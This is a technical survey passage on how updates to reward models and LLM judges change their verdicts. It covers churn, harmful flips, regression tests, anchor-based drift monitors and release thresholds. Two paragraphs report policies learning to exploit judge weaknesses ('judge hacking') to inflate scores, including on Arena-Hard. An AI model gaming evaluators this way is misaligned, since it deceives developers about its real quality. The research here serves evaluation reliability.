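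Wen and colleagues had earlier found a different result. Testing reward models on answers from the policy's own base model raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65, and lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. This is probably because they made their reward models differ by adding random label errors, which should affect all kinds of answers about equally. Razin and colleagues instead varied which answers the reward models learned from. An update that adds new preference data is more like Razin and colleagues' experiment, so its churn on benchmark pairs may differ a lot from its churn on the policy's answers.

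### Reward errors that help

Negative flips don't all harm a policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which reward errors matter in a simplified model where each possible answer y has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. During training, that score changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\big]$$

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives the answer and r̄ is the policy's current average reward.

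Two kinds of error do little damage in this model. If π(y) is close to zero, the reward for y hardly matters. If the mistaken reward is below the average, training doesn't make that answer more likely. In the four-answer example, swapping the scores of C and D would leave both below average, so the swap wouldn't make either more likely.

An error can even help, by keeping the policy away from a mediocre answer. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts out giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 29% and the others 70%. The average reward is then −0.46, and the rates of change are

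$$0.01\times1.46=0.015\;\text{(best)}\qquad 0.29\times1.26=0.36\;\text{(mediocre)}$$

The mediocre answer's score rises about 25 times as fast as the best answer's, only because the policy produces it more often. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and can then take very long to switch to a better one. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average and the policy moves straight towards it.

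Giving a bad answer a middling reward can harm policy training, because the policy can get stuck on that answer even though the evaluator ranks the best answer first.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a real language model, Qwen3 1.7B, on prompts with two formatting constraints, each worth half a point. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. A developer who changes a judge from pass-or-fail verdicts to partial marks could have this problem even if every new mark is accurate.

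This theory is hard to turn into a better test. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and compared the improvement in each policy with the reward model's accuracy. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores an error if the wrong answer scores below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted improvement better, but its rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Counting only the flips that are harmful according to the theory would probably also predict improvement poorly.

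### Whether churn predicts policy change

The direct test would be to train two copies of a policy, one with the old evaluator and one with the new, and compare the difference between the resulting policies with the evaluator's churn. A search of recent papers turned up no such experiment, although one may exist.

The closest experiments train policies with different judges, and their results differ on how much the judge matters. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept the prompts, grading criteria and starting policy the same and changed only the judge. A judge with 32 billion parameters, one with 235 billion and a leading commercial model produced policies of similar quality. This is reassuring for a developer who cares about average quality, but policies with the same average can still differ on many individual answers, just as evaluators can.

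The choice of judge mattered much more in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Only the policies trained with reasoning judges got high ratings from the stronger judge used as the standard. Those policies had learned to write answers that exploit weaknesses in judges, and the same tricks raised their scores on Arena-Hard. So changing the judge can alter a policy drastically, and another judge may wrongly score the result as an improvement.

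Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies against several fixed judges on maths problems with known answers. The judges accepted a growing share of solutions, but the policies' accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations. Policies exploited a judge less if it was better at separating right solutions from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69). This suggests that an update's effect on a judge's false acceptances may matter more than the total churn it causes, because false acceptances are the errors a policy can exploit.

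Churn is a reasonable warning sign for best-of-n selection, especially if the developer measures it on the candidates the system will choose from. There is less reason to rely on it for policy training. Wen and colleagues' correlation of 0.61 is encouraging, but the squeezed reward changed training with no churn, and many flips involve answers that the policy rarely writes or that score below its average. A developer who finds 5% churn on a benchmark can't tell from that whether the next policy will be better, worse or about the same.

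Policy training also varies from run to run, so a direct test requires many runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, 80 times with ordinary PPO, each time using the average score from the same ten reward models as the reward. When a larger reward model scored the resulting policies, 29% were worse than the starting model and the rest were better. With only one training run per version of the evaluator, a developer could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update.

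## Testing a new evaluator before it is deployed

Software developers use regression tests to check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. They keep a fixed set of tests, rerun it after every change, and look at each test whose result is different. A developer can do the same with an evaluator by running the old and new versions on the same stored answers, then inspecting the decisions that changed.

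Comparing only the totals can be misleading even when they improve. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two revisions to a test harness, the program that runs a model's tests and records the results. Both revisions would have passed a rule that accuracy must not fall, although the first changed 11 of 506 test results and the second changed 214. After the second revision, the number of correct verdicts fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% because the calculation excluded tests without a clear verdict, which the revision had increased from 36 to 64. A judge's accuracy can rise in the same way if it declares more ties and the developer excludes ties from the calculation.

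### How updates disrupt the people who rely on a model

Some of the earliest work on this problem was about people who take advice from AI systems. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises accuracy to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients that the doctor doesn't know to check for.

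In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, after an AI adviser recommended an answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when the adviser failed, for example on blue squares.

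Halfway through, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers' scores improved if the update introduced no new errors, for example because the adviser now failed only on small blue squares. If it did introduce new errors, workers scored lower than those whose adviser had stayed at 80%. Scores levelled off again as workers learned the new error pattern, so part of the loss was temporary. The adviser's errors followed a simple rule, and a real judge's errors are probably harder to learn. But someone who checks a judge's verdicts only on maths, because it used to fail there, could miss new errors elsewhere.

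Bansal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance in all six cases, but only 40% to 76% of the previously correct decisions stayed correct.

### Where the new errors occur

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, studied which correct decisions become wrong when a model is updated. They retrained a credit-risk classifier on identical data with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 70.5%, and each retraining turned about 5.5% of the right decisions into wrong ones. The affected decisions varied, so as the researchers compared more pairs of models, the total number of affected items rose to about 800 of the 1,973 in the test set before levelling off. A single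 retraining therefore reveals only some of the decisions at risk.

In another experiment, they updated a classifier of film reviews with extra data in which many comedy reviews had the wrong label. With certain amounts of mislabelling, accuracy rose on both positive and negative reviews but fell on comedies. When 47% of the comedy labels were wrong, comedies made up 59.5% of the negative flips, compared with 20% when none were wrong. A developer who read the negative flips would notice the problem with comedies without having planned to measure accuracy on them.

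Srivastava and colleagues' last example is a fraud filter that searches scanned receipts for fake company names such as "G00gle". An update to the text recognition software raised its overall accuracy from 64% to 77%, but the digit 0 was often confused with the letter o in the new training data. Accuracy on zeros fell from 89% to 10%. They used the accuracy on each character to estimate that the chance of misreading another fake name, "Nlke", rose from 55% to 86%, but they didn't test real receipts. They also point out that new errors may do little harm if the affected items rarely come up in use.

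### A test procedure

These experiments and the earlier results on rerun disagreement suggest the following procedure. The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results.

1. **Freeze the material.** Store the prompts, the answers, and the evaluator's instructions and settings. Include an anchor set with trusted labels and a larger sample of recent, unlabelled items. Don't generate new answers for the second version, because then a change in the answers could look like a change in the evaluator.
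2. **Run both versions at least twice.** One run each is enough for a reward model that always gives the same scores.
3. **Measure churn on the recent items.** Subtract the average rerun disagreement to get excess churn, and count reversals separately from changes that involve a tie.
4. **Label a random sample of the flips.** Don't show the labellers which version made which decision.
5. **Split the flips by topic and margin.** Flips on near-ties are the most likely to be ordinary rerun variation.
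6. **Choose what to do.** The developer can accept the new version, recalibrate its scores, rescore old results with it so that all scores are comparable, or reject it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to replace a judge that produces preference labels. Both versions judge 5,000 recent pairs of answers twice, with no ties allowed. Churn is 13%, or 650 flips. Rerun disagreement is 6% for the old version and 4% for the new one, an average of 5%, so excess churn is 8 points.

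If c is the churn and p is the share of flips that are corrections, accuracy changes by c(2p − 1). To estimate that change to within ±w with 95% confidence, the developer has to label about

$$m=\left(\frac{1.96\,c}{w}\right)^2$$

flips when p is near one half. With 13% churn, this is 163 flips for a precision of ±2 points and about 650 for ±1 point. Labelling random pairs instead would take about 1,250 labels for ±2 points, because 87% of them would be pairs on which the versions agree.

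The developer labels 200 flips and gets these results:

| Topic | Corrections | New errors | Corrections per new error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 46 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Coding | 42 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Safety | 24 | 36 | 0.7 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 1.3 |

The estimated gain in accuracy is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to +3.3. The safety result looks bad but could be due to chance (p = 0.16), so the developer labels the other 135 safety flips. These contain 51 corrections and 84 new errors (p = 0.006). This test uses only the new labels, because the first 60 prompted the check. On 70 of the 84 new errors, each version gave the same verdict in both of its runs, so most of these errors aren't near-ties.

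The developer should therefore keep the old judge for the safety pairs or have people label them. Whether to use the new judge for the other topics depends on how much harm a new error does compared with the good a correction does. If the two are equal, the new judge is worth using for both writing and coding. If the harm is twice as large, the new judge is worth using only for coding.

Träuble and colleagues apply the same cost ratio to individual stored predictions when there are no labels. They estimate the probability of each possible label from the accuracy of every model that has classified the item, and change the stored prediction only if the new label is more probable than the old one by a factor larger than the cost ratio. Suppose two judges with accuracies of 85% and 86% disagree about a pair. The odds that the second is right are

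$$\frac{0.86\times0.15}{0.85\times0.14}=1.08$$

With a cost ratio of 2, the developer would keep the old verdict. This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are unrelated, which is rarely true, so labelled flips are better evidence. A developer who can't rescore everything can use the same probabilities to find the items with the most uncertain labels, which should be rescored first.

### An audit with about 200 calls

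In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang propose a smaller test for judges that give scores. Each version of the judge scores their 48 anchor proposals twice, for a total of 192 calls. The developer then runs three checks in order and stops at the first one that finds a problem.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | More than half of the new scores are identical, or separation is below 0.30 | Don't use the new judge |
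| Order | Kendall's tau between the versions is lower than between two runs of either version | Rescore old results or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree about whether more than 10% of anchors pass | Recalibrate |

Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors, divided by the typical spread within each group.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing data from their three open-weight version changes, so they needed new version changes for a fair test. They used two pairs of commercial models and ran each version three times.

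| | GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash → V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | 3.52 → 3.11 | 1.78 → 2.12 |
| Disagreement about passing | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Recommended action | Recalibrate | Recalibrate |

The recommendation was sound for GPT, since recalibration also reduced disagreement on the larger set of proposals. There was no such follow-up for DeepSeek. The GPT result was also close. The versions disagreed on 6 of the 48 anchors, and if they had disagreed on only 4, the audit would have recommended no action.

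A bigger problem is that this test applied the separation and disagreement thresholds but not the order check. On the anchors, Kendall's tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for reruns. Applying all three checks in the published order would therefore have led the developer to rescore old results instead of recalibrating. The three open-weight pairs would also have failed the order check. The order check makes no allowance for chance and sets no minimum size for the change, so almost any real change could trigger it.

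For judges that still work normally, about 24 anchors were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis as all 48, provided they included both sound and flawed proposals. The separation check was less reliable for the Mistral version that gave nearly everything the same score. That version's separation of 0.24 was so close to the threshold that the check caught the problem in only 51% of resampled anchor sets. The share of identical scores, about 90% on the anchors, was a much clearer sign of the problem.

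### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Testing an evaluator before deployment doesn't protect against changes that its provider makes later without telling anyone. If a chatbot's average score then drops, the chatbot may have got worse or the evaluator may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) separates the two by mixing anchors into the stream of live answers. The anchors are old answers with human scores, so a change in the chatbot can't affect them.

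After every few live answers, the judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. Let gᵢ be the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let g₀ be its average at the start. The monitor calculates

$$M_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big[1+\lambda_i(g_0-g_i)\big]$$

where λᵢ is a positive number chosen from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that M ever reaches 100 to 1%. If the judge becomes stricter, M tends to grow. With λ = 1 and a steady drop of 0.05 in the rescaled gap, it reaches 100 after 95 anchors. A second version with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge.

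With five scoring criteria and two directions, the monitor tracks ten such products and raises an alarm if any of them reaches 100. The chance of a false alarm about the judge is therefore at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues. Ordinary significance tests lose this guarantee when repeated after every new score. In Yitao Li's experiments, a repeated test at the usual 5% level raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

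A separate monitor raises an alarm if the chatbot's scores fall. The rule attributes this alarm to a change in the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or follows within a set number of live answers called the guard window. Otherwise, it attributes the alarm to the chatbot. A longer window delays the diagnosis but allows more time to detect a change in the judge using the anchors.

The tests used chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five answers. When a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 50 of 60 TL;DR runs, typically after about 500 answers. It never attributed the change to the chatbot, but the new judge was more lenient, so it couldn't have caused a false drop in scores.

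Stricter instructions were a harder test because they did lower the scores. With a guard window of 300 answers, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs in the results table, although the abstract gives the second figure as 240. In half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, and attributing the drop to the judge still counted as correct under the rule, so a developer who gets this result still has to check the chatbot.

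The method fails if there are too few anchors. One test used an artificial shift in the judge's scores and a guard window of 50. With the full set of anchors, the monitor wrongly attributed the shift to the chatbot in none of 120 HelpSteer2 runs. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 answers, it did so in 98 of 120.

The monitor also tracks only the average gap, so it can miss changes that cancel out. A developer can detect these by storing the judge's original score for each anchor and counting how many scores change.

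### Errors that fixed anchors miss

Even a judge that hasn't changed can make different errors on a new system's answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three judges assess code from 35 versions of a coding agent, then compared their verdicts with the results of running the code. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted code that failed. Fixed anchors can't reveal this because they don't include the new agent's code.

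Correcting for the judge's known error rates can make the problem worse. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of working code and 30% of faulty code. If it accepts a share q of an agent's work, the standard estimate of the agent's true success rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-0.30}{0.90-0.30}$$

Two versions of the agent both succeed half the time, but the new version's faulty code is more convincing, and the judge accepts 36% of it. The judge accepts 60% of the old version's work and 63% of the new version's, a false gain of 3 points. Correcting both figures with error rates measured on the old version gives 50% and 55%, which raises the false gain to 5 points. In Jiapeng Li's data, using the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies. The remedy is to label current answers from both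 versions on the same tasks.

Anchors can also misrepresent the items that the evaluator will judge in use. In Zhang and Yang's audit, the GPT versions gave different pass decisions on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the other proposals. For Gemma, the anchors exaggerated the change, with an average shift of 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the other proposals. The procedure therefore also measures churn on recent items.

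### Test sets that wear out

Each time developers learn whether a version passed, they can adjust the next one to suit the test. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many labels are needed to keep the results reliable despite this. The table shows how many labels the paper's basic method requires to measure accuracy to within 1 point with 99.99% reliability.

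| Use of the test set | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| One model | 46,000 |
| 32 models, results hidden from the developers | 63,000 |
| 32 models, developers see each pass or fail | 157,000 |

Allowing an error of 5 points reduces the last figure to about 6,300, and other techniques from Renggli and colleagues cut the number of labels needed for common tests by a factor of up to 100. They estimate that two to four engineers can produce 30,000 to 60,000 labels in a day at two seconds each, but comparing two long answers takes much longer. A team with a small anchor set should therefore hide the individual results from whoever is adjusting the evaluator, and replace the anchors regularly. The system built by Renggli and colleagues warns users when a test set has reached its limit, and developers can then use the old items for ordinary development.

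Old evaluators can also become unavailable. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. A developer who has stored two runs of the old version can still measure churn and rerun disagreement on the items in those runs, but not on new ones. It's therefore worth collecting both runs on a large, varied sample while the old version is available.

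### Setting a release threshold

Renggli and colleagues let developers write release conditions, such as a gain of at least 1 point in accuracy or changes to no more than 10% of predictions. But a 10% limit doesn't suit every evaluator. Yorke's judge changed 21% of its outcomes between identical runs, so it would exceed the limit even if nobody had modified it. When Shewale and colleagues used NF4 to compress the largest of their reward models, only 1.2% of its decisions changed, so a 10% limit would allow a version that changed eight times as many.

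The right limit on excess churn depends on how people use the evaluator's decisions. If an evaluator screens 100,000 answers a day for safety, a negative flip rate of 0.5% means 500 new errors every day. The same rate would hardly affect a leaderboard if the errors were spread evenly across the systems it ranks.
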